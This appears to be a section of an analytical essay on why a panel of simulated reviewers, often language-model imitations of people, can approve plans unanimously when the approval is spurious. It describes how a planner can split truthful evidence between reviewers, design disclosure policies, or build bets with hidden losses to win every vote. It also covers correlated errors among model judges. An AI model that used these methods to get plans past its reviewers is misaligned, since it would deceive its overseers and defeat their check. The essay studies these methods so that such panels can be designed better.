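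Pivato and Tchouante add an example in which the decision-maker acting for the group, like its members, has only part of the evidence. She and two individuals have each learned something different. All three give a probability of three quarters to an event that would make one option better for everyone, yet the evidence of any two of them together proves that the event has not happened. The three have different priors, but Pivato and Tchouante note that similar examples are easy to build with a common prior. Complementary ignorance can therefore arise even when nobody disagrees about values or priors and nobody intends to mislead. A planner that had read only one of the surveys could propose the town in good faith.

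### When unanimity is the sign that a plan will fail

In the aquifer example, the reviewers would also have approved the town if the river or the snowmelt had been real. Mongin's urn shows that unanimous approval can be a reliable sign of a bad plan. As before, one ball in ten is white, and each of the two people sees only the ball she draws. Before anyone draws, the probability that they will draw an even number of white balls is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

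Mongin's question is about probabilities, but we can extend it to a plan that is worth +1 to both people if the number is odd and −1 if it is even. Someone who draws a white ball gives "odd" a probability of 0.90, so they expect +0.80 from the plan. Someone who draws a black ball gives "odd" a probability of 0.10, so they expect −0.80.

| Balls drawn | Probability | Votes | Actual value of the plan |
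|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.01 | Both approve | −1 |
| One white, one black | 0.18 | One approves, one rejects | +1 |
| Both black | 0.81 | Both reject | −1 |

Both people approve the plan only when both balls are white, and then it is always bad. The plan is good only when they disagree. If one of them could decide alone, she would approve the plan a tenth of the time, and nine out of every ten of her approvals would be right. Giving the other person a veto makes approval rarer, as a veto is meant to, but it blocks all nine of the correct approvals and leaves only the wrong one.

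Each person's own calculation is still sound. When she approves a plan, it is worth +0.80 on average by her prior. But that average covers all her approvals, most of which the other person would veto, and it does not apply to the few plans both approve. A designer therefore cannot infer the quality of unanimously approved plans from the quality of each reviewer's separate judgments.

Mongin also gave up his tentative repair of the Pareto principle because of the urn example. Under that repair, unanimity is binding if people rank both the events and the outcomes in the same order. When both balls are white, both people think "odd" more likely than "even", and both prefer +1 to −1. An observer must therefore prefer this plan to its mirror image, which pays +1 if the number is even. If she maximises expected value, she would prefer it only if she too thinks "odd" more likely. But an observer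 who hears both estimates can infer that both balls were white, and so knows that the number is even.

She could also go wrong by applying the multiplication rule directly to "odd" and "even" instead of to the four possible pairs of colours, where it works. The two estimates of 0.10 for "even" would then give a pooled probability of about 0.3 percent, when the correct figure is 100 percent. The rule fails because the draws are not independent once the parity is known. If the number is even, the two balls must have the same colour. A panel that reports probabilities only for broad outcomes, such as whether a plan will succeed, may not give an observer enough detail to pool correctly.

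### What "none would endorse it if fully informed" can mean

If both reviewers had known that the aquifer was dry, neither would have endorsed the town. This is not enough to conclude that nobody really wants the future the planner found.

A reviewer approves only if her expected value is above 0, so she must give some probability to a state in which she gains. When the reviewers share the same values, everyone gains in that state. A unanimously approved plan therefore cannot be bad for everyone in every state, however the evidence is divided.

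"None would endorse it if fully informed" can thus be true only of the actual state. If the river refilled the aquifer, the same supporters would all approve the same town when fully informed. A critic who uses the phrase is therefore making a claim about hydrology as well as about the panel, and needs evidence for it. A designer cannot test the claim just by simulating fully informed reviewers, because somebody must first find out which state is the actual one. If nobody knows, a designer can at most simulate the reviewers in each state and report the states in which they object.

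The argument limits the states in which a plan can lose, but not how much it can lose in them. If a plan gains *G* in its good states and loses *L* in its bad ones, a reviewer approves if she gives the bad states a probability below *G*/(*G* + *L*). For the town this threshold is one fifth, and a loss of 99 would lower it to one percent. Suppose the prior gives a dry aquifer a probability of 0.004 and divides the rest equally between the river and snowmelt. After reading one survey, each reviewer gives a dry aquifer a probability of about 0.008 and expects +0.20, so both approve, even though the two surveys together show that the town will lose 99.

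### When the planner decides what each reviewer reads

So far, A and B have read different surveys by chance. Now suppose the planner has both surveys, must not state anything false, and must give the panel every piece of evidence. It sends the snowmelt survey to A and the river survey to B. Everything it tells them is true, and the panel as a whole has received all the evidence. If it had sent both surveys to either reviewer, she would have vetoed the town.

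The planner could win the vote without dividing the evidence. The reviewers expected +0.50 before they read anything, so disclosing nothing would have worked better. Dividing the evidence is useful to a planner that has to disclose it, which suggests that requiring a planner to inform the panel as a whole is a weaker safeguard than requiring it to inform every member.

For A's estimate of 0.18 to be correct, the planner must also have been equally likely to send her the snowmelt survey whether the river refilled the aquifer or nothing did. If she knew that the planner sent single surveys only when the aquifer was dry, she could infer from receiving one that it was dry. The correct estimate therefore depends on whether she knows the planner's *disclosure policy*, the rule that determines what it tells her in each state.

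In another invented case, a plan is sound with probability 0.70 and otherwise has one of two defects, each with probability 0.15. It is worth +1 if sound and −4 if defective, so on the prior it is worth 0.70 − 1.20 = −0.50 and a reviewer would reject it. The planner always names one defect that the plan does not have, choosing at random if the plan has neither. A reviewer who takes this statement at face value rules out that defect, raises the probability that the plan is sound to 0.70/0.85 = 0.82, and expects a value of +0.12. She therefore approves the plan whether or not it is sound.

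A reviewer who knows the policy realises that she would have heard a reassuring statement whether the plan was sound or defective. The probability that the plan is sound therefore stays at 0.70, and she rejects it. Both reviewers heard the same true statement and differ only in whether they considered what the planner would have told them if the facts had been different.

### How far persuasion can go when reviewers know the policy

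A reviewer who knows the policy can still be persuaded. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30 percent of the time if he finds out everything.

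The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imperfect investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.60. Half of the defendants it incriminates are innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants. She convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be if she always acquitted.

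The prosecutor's power is limited because a rational person's possible later beliefs must average to her prior. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of later beliefs whose average is the prior, there is an investigation that can produce it.

For a plan, the same restriction gives

EV(a) on the prior = Σₘ P(m) × EV(a) after message m

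where the sum covers every message that the planner might send. If a reviewer approved after every message, each term on the right would be positive, and so would the value on the prior. A reviewer who knows the disclosure policy and updates correctly therefore cannot be someone who always approves a plan that is worth less than 0 on her prior. One such reviewer is enough to stop the whole panel from always approving it.

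However, the planner can still succeed very often within this limit. In the example with two defects, it could recommend the plan whenever it is sound and in seven twelfths of the cases when it is defective, for a total probability of 0.70 + 0.30 × 7/12 = 0.875. A recommended plan is then sound with probability 0.80 and worth 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so the reviewer breaks even. If the planner recommends defective plans slightly less often, her expected value rises above 0 and she approves. A plan that she would have rejected outright can thus pass almost 87.5 percent of the time, and nearly a fifth of the plans that pass will be defective.

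The limit also concerns what the reviewer expects, which may differ from what happens. Suppose the planner's prior probability that the plan is sound is 0.95, while the reviewer's is still 0.70. Under the same policy, the planner expects to recommend the plan about 98 percent of the time. If the planner's prior matches the real frequencies, the reviewer will almost always approve, without breaking the rule that her later beliefs must average to her own prior. Frequent approval therefore does not prove that a reviewer has been careless when priors differ. A planner can also gain simply by revealing facts that it expects to be more favourable than she does.

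All these results assume that reviewers are like the decision-makers Kamenica (2019) describes, who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. To meet this standard, a simulated reviewer would have to know what the planner would have written in every other state and use that knowledge. A reviewer who merely reads a truthful briefing is more like the one who heard about the missing defect and approved regardless.

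### Persuading a whole panel

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) extends the theory to a sender who needs every voter in a group to approve a project. Each voter gains if the project is good in the respect that matters to her and loses if it is bad. Some voters would lose more than others, so they need more convincing. The sender publicly commits to a disclosure policy, then privately gives each voter her own message.

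If the project is good or bad for everyone at once, the planner does exactly as well as if he faced only the most demanding reviewer. Adding reviewers with the same values and the same prior would not lower the 87.5 percent. Adding one who loses 9 from a defective plan instead of 4 would lower it to about 78 percent, because the planner would have to satisfy her.

When the project can be good for some voters and bad for others, the sender's best policy depends on what evidence he can show them. Bardhi and Guo consider the case where each voter receives evidence only about her own concern. The sender may then tell the most demanding voters the full truth about their concerns, even though he could get their approval with less. Because the voters' interests are correlated, this approval is good news for the others, and the most lenient voters approve without further evidence. Bardhi and Guo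 call the well-informed voters "information guards". If a simulated panel followed a similar pattern, we could not safely assume that every reviewer had examined the plan as closely as its best-informed critic.

Requiring unanimity does protect the group in one respect. Bardhi and Guo show that under any weaker rule, a sender who can base every voter's evidence on everyone's concerns can get the project approved with certainty, whether it is good or bad. If everyone else will approve, a voter has no reason to refuse, because one vote makes no difference. They also show that the result does not depend on votes never mattering, because in very similar policies each vote is sometimes decisive and each voter strictly prefers to approve when the sender recommends it. They cite a 2015 result by Schnakenberg that a sender who must address all voters publicly can secure certain approval under some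 priors, but only if no voter has a veto.

Under unanimity, Bardhi and Guo find that it makes no difference to the sender whether voters can see each other's messages. Secrecy does matter in the aquifer example, where the town passes only as long as A and B do not see each other's surveys, because the surveys already exist and the planner has to hand them over. Bardhi and Guo's sender can choose how much evidence to produce, and a planner with that freedom could win approval for the town by commissioning no surveys at all.

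Their voters are also more sophisticated than the reviewers described so far, who vote on their own estimates. Under a unanimity rule, a yes vote changes the result only if everyone else votes yes too. A voter can therefore ask what the others must have seen to approve, and judge the project on that assumption. This reasoning solves the urn problem. Someone who draws a white ball, and expects the other person to vote on his own estimate, realises that her approval matters only if he drew a white ball too. The plan is then worth −1, so she votes no.

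The same reasoning does not help the reviewers of the town. Suppose A's survey always reveals whether snowmelt refills the aquifer, B's always reveals whether the river does, and both reviewers know this. B approves whatever he finds, because he expects +1 if the river refills the aquifer and +0.09 if it doesn't. A therefore learns nothing from assuming that B will approve, and her probability for a dry aquifer stays at 0.18.

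The limit on persuasion does not help either, because the town's expected value under the prior is +0.50. Careful reviewers who understand exactly how the planner distributes the surveys will still approve the town in all three states. If even one of them read both surveys, she would veto the town only when the aquifer was dry, and the average value of the panel's decisions would rise from +0.50 to +0.90.

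## Why simulated reviewers hold different beliefs

The reviewers of the new town held different beliefs because the planner had sent them different surveys. Simulated reviewers can also disagree after reading the same documents, for reasons that depend on what the designer simulates. The designer could simulate an idealised version of each person, who knows things the person does not, or have a language model imitate the person as she is now, using her answers in interviews and surveys. Idealised versions exist only in proposals so far, but researchers have built and tested thousands of imitations.

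### What people would want if they knew more

In the best-known proposal to consult idealised people, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition and box A his decision.

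The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky describes coherence as strong agreement, without strong disagreement, between wishes that are neither self-contradictory nor unpredictable. It is not a majority vote, since a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. Later in the essay, he suspects that these rules belong to a later stage of the design. The definition allows people to agree for different reasons. Both duellists want to fight, so their wishes would cohere if the AI left their beliefs unchanged.

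But the AI is meant to correct such beliefs, which would end any unanimity that depends on reviewers disagreeing about which state is actual. Conflicts of value would remain. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which a delegate negotiates for each person as if a random draw would settle the vote. In the post's thought experiment, every delegate represents its person perfectly, but someone who wants everyone else to suffer still gains bargaining power, because the others must offer him something to give up that demand. None of the delegates has made a factual mistake, so better information would not resolve the conflict.

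The post also argues that in a very large group, anything a powerful AI might do, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. A rule that allowed only actions that benefit everyone would then leave the AI with no options. This claim may be too strong for modest proposals that compensate the losers. But if it is roughly right, a large panel that keeps approving ambitious plans probably contains reviewers who don't yet know they will lose.

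### What extrapolation leaves people to disagree about

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI supplies the facts by combining a model of Fred's mind with its own knowledge of where the diamond is. If the AI does not know whether a bridge will transform a community, the extrapolated people will not know either, and they may start from different priors.

Suppose the two camps' beliefs about the bridge were priors, with the modernisers giving transformation a 90 percent chance and the traditionalists 10 percent. Both camps now study the same complete file of evidence, which favours transformation by 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the modernisers move to 95 percent and the traditionalists to 18 percent. They expect +2.83 and +0.27, so both still approve, for opposite reasons. Both would still approve after any file that favoured transformation by less than 3 to 1, or no transformation by less than 135 to 1.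 Giving people more facts does not guarantee that they share a prior, and the claim that perfectly rational people would share one is a further assumption.

The order and choice of information could also affect what simulated reviewers believe. People often reach different beliefs when they get the same evidence in a different order, partly because what they learn first affects whom they trust and what they read next. This wouldn't happen to someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a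 computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game on a grid will end. An AI that extrapolated both would have to choose what to teach each of them first.

Finally, the AI might stop extrapolating early. Yudkowsky uses the term *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. She would readily agree to a short-distance wish once she heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He wants distance to weaken an extrapolated "yes" much faster than an extrapolated "no", so that people's remote future selves can stop a plan more easily than they can start one.

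This is a sensible precaution, but it means that approval must come mainly from versions of people who are close to their present selves. One sentence is enough to tell a close version of Fred where the diamond is, but he may still hold most of his old opinions about economics or ecology, which would take years to revise. Forecasts about a proposed future depend on those opinions, so the selves with the most power to approve a plan are also the most likely to approve it for conflicting reasons.

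### Whether each person has only one informed self

Philosophers had already criticized the theory that what is good for someone is whatever she would want for herself with full information. They questioned whether there is a single answer to what she would want.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that a fully informed person would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that some of these experiences exclude one another. Someone who has already experienced many other lives cannot experience the life of an Amish person who knows little of other ways of living, because that ignorance is part of what his life is like. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would eventually have to remember them all, and it is unclear why we should trust her judgment then. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information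 Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that what people take from information depends on their character, which so much information would change. The informed person might then be too different from the original person to speak for her.

These objections are mainly about values, but they also create a problem for a panel. If Fred could become several different informed people, a designer who simulates only one of them has chosen for Fred which one to become. She could simulate many and check whether they all vote the same way. Suppose one future Fred has become an engineer and approves a dam because he expects it to flood the old village, which he wants to leave behind. Another has stayed close to his elders and approves the dam because he expects the village to stay dry. Fred's vote is predictable, so it has no spread, but this is spurious unanimity within one person, because the two Freds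 expect opposite outcomes.

### How closely language models imitate particular people

Imitations avoid some of these problems because there is a real person to compare them with. Researchers already use them to judge policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses agents built from survey data to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

Much of this work follows *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). For the study, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. To simulate someone, the researchers put their interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks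 later.

That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In the revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. Simulations given only a person's demographics matched 60.4 percent of that person's answers, those given the interview matched 69.4 percent, and those given both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8 percent. Predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3 percent, which is about 75 percent of people's own consistency. The interviews clearly helped, but most of the headline figure can be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

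*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results on new questions. Each "digital twin" was a language model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. The average correlation between people and their twins was only about 0.20. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only people's demographics and 0.734 for a model given no information about them. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no information than to those of the people they represented.

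The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins' answers to a given question distinguished people from one another, which is harder than predicting one person's answers across many questions. Their main results came from an older model, GPT-4.1, although they tried several newer ones without much improvement. When Park and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons, simulations with both interviews and surveys resembled the person more often than a generic simulation did, by 73 to 64 percent. But the richer information did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games. A vote on an unfamiliar future is probably closer to Peng and colleagues' new questions than to a standard survey, so a designer should not assume the higher accuracy.

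Simulated people also differ from one another too little. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This lack of variation can hide spurious unanimity as well as create agreement. Suppose simulations of the duellists put each man's confidence at 67.5 percent, halfway between his real 85 percent and an even chance. Each would then expect −0.95 from the duel and refuse to fight, although both real men want to. If a simulation instead made people's values too similar, it could remove a real objection and produce approval that the real people would not give.

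### Whether a simulation keeps a person's beliefs about facts

These studies mostly measure attitudes, but the economic results depend on beliefs about facts. A simulation could correctly represent what someone wants but still get her expectations wrong.

Peng and colleagues found signs of this in a study of fees and surcharges. The twins knew far more about the fees than the people did, but on average judged them about as fair as people did. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated schoolchildren, which it calls "competence leakage", where a model that is supposed to have a child's misconceptions uses knowledge the child lacks.

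Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, measured such leakage in ratings, which have no correct answer. They paired obscure real things, such as food supplements and brands, with invented ones that had similar names, and told the model that the person it was playing had never heard of the real item. When asked directly, the model never claimed to know the item. But it rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale. When asked about the hazards of household chemicals and food additives, it rated real items with a bad record lower than their invented counterparts. The researchers did not test real people, who might also respond to hints in a name. Still, a simulated reviewer's denial that she knows something is poor evidence that it does not affect her vote.

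Leakage might occasionally improve a panel's decisions. If the model had learned in training that the aquifer was dry, it might make both reviewers doubtful about the town, even though each was supposed to have read only one survey. But the panel would no longer represent those two people, and their stated reasons would not explain their votes. Such leakage also could not help with a survey the model had never seen.

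Asking people what they believe seems to be the best remedy. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain to state their positions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading online comments about them. Six language models then simulated each person. When the models were given a person's first position, five of the six showed no consistent bias in predicting the second. When they had to infer the first position from demographics and personality, all six failed. The simulated people also changed position more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and chose neutral positions too often. The study measured opinions rather than beliefs about facts, but it suggests that a designer can't derive a reviewer's starting position from a general description.

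*Belief-Sim* (2026) deals more directly with factual belief, because it simulates who will fall for misinformation. The models' own knowledge made them slightly too likely to predict that a person would not be fooled by a false claim. Giving the models that person's recorded beliefs largely removed this bias, although other errors remained. When a person's beliefs have not been recorded, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests having a second model estimate how likely someone with the same background is to know a fact, and letting the simulation use the fact only with that probability.

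Even simulated reviewers with the right beliefs may follow those beliefs more closely than real people would. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) finds that simulated people exaggerate the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. Real people also share things for social or emotional reasons. Simulated reviewers may therefore fit the expected-value model better than the people they represent, which makes their reasons easier to analyse but less informative about real votes.

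### Where a simulated disagreement comes from

Suppose a simulated traditionalist gives transformation a probability of 10 percent. That number may come from the real person's beliefs, from the model's stereotype of people from small towns, or from a prompt in which the designer described her as sceptical of big projects.

A designer can partly separate these explanations by asking the real person for their probability and comparing it with the simulation's. If the two differ, she can remove everything about the person from the prompt and run the model again. Getting the same number would suggest that it never came from the description of the person. She can also reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the number changes, it depends at least partly on the wording.

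Sometimes all of the disagreement comes from the prompt. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) created 14 simulated raters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, by writing a description of each. The raters gave them varied ratings for testing ways to combine judges, but don't show how real children or professors disagree. They also cite evidence that small changes in wording can substantially alter a model's judgments. The northern reviewer of the merger would change her vote if her probability fell from 85 to 80 percent, so a planner that could choose the wording might be able to change her vote without changing the plan.

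The source of the reviewers' beliefs matters because the economic results describe conflicts between people's actual beliefs. If the traditionalist's 10 percent came from a stereotype, the simulated vote may be spurious even though the real community agrees for the same reasons. The simulation can also hide a real conflict if the model assigns its own forecast to every reviewer.

### Reviewers who share a mistake

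Other groups of AI systems have reached false consensus. This is a particular danger when one model plays every reviewer, because a false belief in the model can enter every reviewer's reasoning.

Even different models are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives nearly the same answer:

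*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 = 3.5

By this formula, with a correlation of 0.21, adding judges could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 4.8 (1/0.21) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, an invented figure for a panel built on one model, a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge and finds that the two make correlated errors, even in more expensive versions. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Shared training might explain this, but so might unstated conventions among the human raters, and the data could not show which. These studies also concern judgments that researchers could check against trusted labels, so they apply to reviewers'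 forecasts but not to differences in values, which are not errors of this kind.

Combining beliefs does not correct a shared mistake and can make it worse. Suppose the prior probability of a dry aquifer is 10 percent, and a model has learned from an outdated map that a river refills the aquifer. Two reviewers built on this model each give a dry aquifer a probability of 2 percent, so each expects the town to be worth +0.90. Averaging their beliefs leaves the probability at 2 percent. Multiplying their beliefs and dividing by the prior gave the right answer when A and B had read different surveys, but here it lowers the probability to about 0.4 percent because it counts one map as two independent pieces of evidence.

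### Comparing the reasons

No published study seems to have tested how to distinguish a shared mistake from spurious unanimity in a simulated panel. The definitions suggest comparing the reviewers' beliefs and values separately.

| Why everyone approves | Beliefs about the states | Values | Votes if everyone knew the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed beliefs and values (the bridge) | Different | Different | Split |
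| Divided evidence (the town) | Different, though a summary figure may match | The same | All against, if the aquifer is dry |
| Shared mistake (the outdated map) | The same | The same | All against, if the aquifer is dry |

Comparing written explanations is less reliable. *Unanimously Wrong* predicts that models' rationales will diverge when they share an error, so different explanations do not prove that reviewers hold different beliefs. One supporter of the town might mention the river and another the old wells that have never run dry. Unlike the two camps' reasons for wanting the bridge, these reasons could both be right, and both supporters might be defending a conclusion that came from the same map.

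A designer can also infer beliefs from votes on altered plans, without relying on what reviewers say about themselves. Suppose she asks A and B to vote on a version of the town that can use only river water. This version is still worth +1 if the river refills the aquifer and −4 if it does not. A, who has ruled out snowmelt, still expects +0.09 and approves. B, who has ruled out the river, expects −4 and refuses. The two reviewers who relied on the outdated map would both approve, because both expect the river to refill the aquifer.

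When the reviewers' beliefs match, the panel's approval depends on one belief. That belief may be correct, but somebody has to check it against evidence from outside the model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a panel that reviews proposed futures, these would have to be past proposals whose results are known, preferably ones the model did not encounter in training.

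## How a planner can construct a future that every reviewer approves

A planner that divides two surveys between two reviewers has to control what they read. If the reviewers already give different probabilities to some event, it is easier to write a plan from which each of them gains if she is right about that event. Economists know when this is possible, because it is the same problem as getting people to bet against each other.

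### When everyone will accept a bet

In this literature, a *bet* is a set of payments among people that add up to 0 in every state. Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, calls a bet "agreeable" if everyone expects to gain from it, whatever evidence each has seen. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, proved that, with finitely many states, an agreeable bet exists whenever people's beliefs could not all have come from a common prior. No agreeable bet exists if their beliefs could all have come from a common prior.

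*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short geometric proof. Suppose there are two reviewers and three states, with each state at a corner of a triangle. Every belief is a point in the triangle, closer to the corners of the states it makes more likely. If the two reviewers' beliefs differ, a straight line can pass between their points. Each corner is then assigned a number, positive on the first reviewer's side of the line and negative on the second's, chosen so that any belief on the line has an expected value of 0. The expected value is therefore positive under the first reviewer's belief and negative under the second's. If the second reviewer pays the first the amount assigned to the state that occurs, with a negative amount meaning that the first pays the second, both expect to gain. With more states, the same argument works with a flat surface called a *separating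 hyperplane* in place of the line.

A reviewer with private evidence would have held a different belief if she had seen something else. Samet represents her by all these possible beliefs and every mixture of them, which fill a region of the triangle. Reviewers have a common prior exactly when their regions share a point. If two regions do not touch, a line between them gives a bet that both reviewers will accept whatever they have seen. Three regions can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, so for larger groups Samet treats all the reviewers' beliefs as one point in a bigger space. He then separates the possible points from those at which all the beliefs are equal. The resulting bet might leave one reviewer expecting a loss, but the others expect to gain enough to compensate her with a fixed payment.

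The theorem concerns the beliefs people hold now, which may fit a common prior even if they started from different ones. In one of Hellman's examples, two people begin with different beliefs about eight states. One thinks states 7 and 8 are likelier than the others, and the other thinks states 5 to 8 are likelier than states 1 to 4. The first person then learns whether the actual state is among 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 8, and the second learns whether it is among 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. Each now gives equal probabilities to the states that remain, as if both had started by thinking all eight equally likely, so no bet is agreeable to both.

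The reviewers of the new town had a common prior, so no bet is agreeable to them either. A planner might still get them to accept a bet. A, who has ruled out snowmelt, would gladly bet on the river against B, who has ruled out the river. But if A knew that B's survey was about the river, she could infer from his willingness to bet what he had read, and she would withdraw. People would still want an agreeable bet after reasoning this way because, as Samet points out, it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Each person knows that the others expect to gain, knows that they know it of her, and so on. Showing the reviewers each other's votes would therefore not stop a planner from exploiting a disagreement that makes a bet agreeable.

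### A plan that costs the reviewers something whatever happens

A bet by itself only moves value from one reviewer to another. A planner can use it because people who expect to gain will accept a drawback.

Suppose one reviewer thinks an event 70 percent likely and another thinks it 40 percent likely. Suppose also that the plan deals in something they value equally, such as small amounts of money, so that we can add their gains and losses together. Under the plan, the first reviewer pays the second 0.55 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The second reviewer has to pay out on the ticket. They expect

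first reviewer: 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15

second reviewer: 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15

The planner can now take 0.14 from each of them and keep both votes.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected on her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | +0.31 | −0.69 | +0.01 |
| Second reviewer | −0.59 | +0.41 | +0.01 |
| The pair together | −0.28 | −0.28 | |

The pair loses 0.28 in both states, so the loss does not depend on any forecast. If both reviewers held the averaged belief of 0.55, each would expect to lose 0.14 and would vote no.

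A real proposal would be unlikely to mention tickets. It might send extra tax revenue to the north if the population grows and to the south if it shrinks, with each region's reviewer confident of the forecast that favours her. The planner also doesn't have to keep what the regions give up. The proposal could instead fund an expensive administration or damage something both regions care about.

### How much a plan can hide

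The planner could not have taken much more than 0.28. To see why, let *v*₁(*s*) and *v*₂(*s*) be the plan's values to the two reviewers in state *s*, and suppose that together they lose at least *L* in every state. Then *v*₂(*s*) is at most −*L* − *v*₁(*s*). The second reviewer approves, so her expected value is above 0, which requires

L < −Σ P₂(s) × v₁(s)

The first reviewer approves too, so Σ P₁(s) × v₁(s) is above 0, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

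L < Σ (P₁(s) − P₂(s)) × v₁(s)

The right-hand side is largest when *v*₁ takes its highest value in every state that the first reviewer thinks likelier than the second does, and its lowest value everywhere else. How large it can get depends on the *total variation distance* between the two beliefs, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. (It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for the separate states.) This gives

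L < (highest v₁ − lowest v₁) × total variation distance

In the ticket plan, the first reviewer's outcomes are 1 apart and the beliefs differ by 0.30, so the hidden loss must stay below 0.30.

Hellman proves a more general theorem that covers larger groups and people with private evidence. He measures how far a group's beliefs are from fitting a common prior, and shows that this distance limits how much every member can expect to gain from a bet with given stakes. For two reviewers with fixed beliefs, his distance equals the total variation distance, and his theorem gives the same limit.

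Similar beliefs give reviewers little protection if the stakes can grow. If one reviewer thinks an event is 51 percent likely and another thinks it is 50 percent likely, a planner can make them lose almost 0.01 between them when the stakes are 1, and almost 10 when the stakes are 1,000. In Hellman's illustration, if a group is within about a billionth of having a common prior, its members can each expect to gain more than a few pennies only from a bet with billions of dollars at stake in some states. A designer could limit the hidden loss by limiting how much a plan's effect on a reviewer may vary between states. That limit would also block insurance, which has to pay out in some states and not others.

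### A plan that both reviewers may regret

Somebody always wins under the ticket plan, so a fully informed panel would never reject it unanimously. With a third state, the planner can construct a plan that every reviewer approves but that a fully informed panel could unanimously reject.

In another invented case, two coastal towns each have a small harbour, and the planner proposes to close both so that a shipping company can build one large port. The company may build it in the first town, build it in the second, or abandon the project. Each town's reviewer gives the plan a value of +1 if her town gets the port. Otherwise she gives it −1, because her town will have no harbour. The first reviewer's probabilities for the three states are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second reviewer's are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each reviewer's expected value is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.6, so both approve.

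| Standard | Probabilities of the three states | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's own belief | Different | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Averaged beliefs | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Pooled evidence | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Full information, port in the first town | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Full information, port in the second town | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
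| Full information, project abandoned | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | −1 |

The row for pooled evidence assumes that both reviewers once thought the three states equally likely and then saw independent evidence. Other assumptions would change the figures, but at least one reviewer would still vote no, however their beliefs or evidence were combined into one belief. A reviewer approves only if she thinks her own town is more than 50 percent likely to get the port, and no single belief can give both towns more than 50 percent.

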